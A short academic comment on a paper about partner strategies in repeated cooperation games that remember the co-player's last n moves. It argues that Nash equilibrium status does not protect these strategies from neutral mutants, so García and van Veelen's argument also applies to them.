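*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* identifies partner strategies among those that react to the co-player's last n moves. These strategies are Nash equilibria that sustain full cooperation, even against co-players who remember more. But being a Nash equilibrium doesn't protect a strategy from neutral mutants, so García and van Veelen's argument applies to deterministic partner strategies too.
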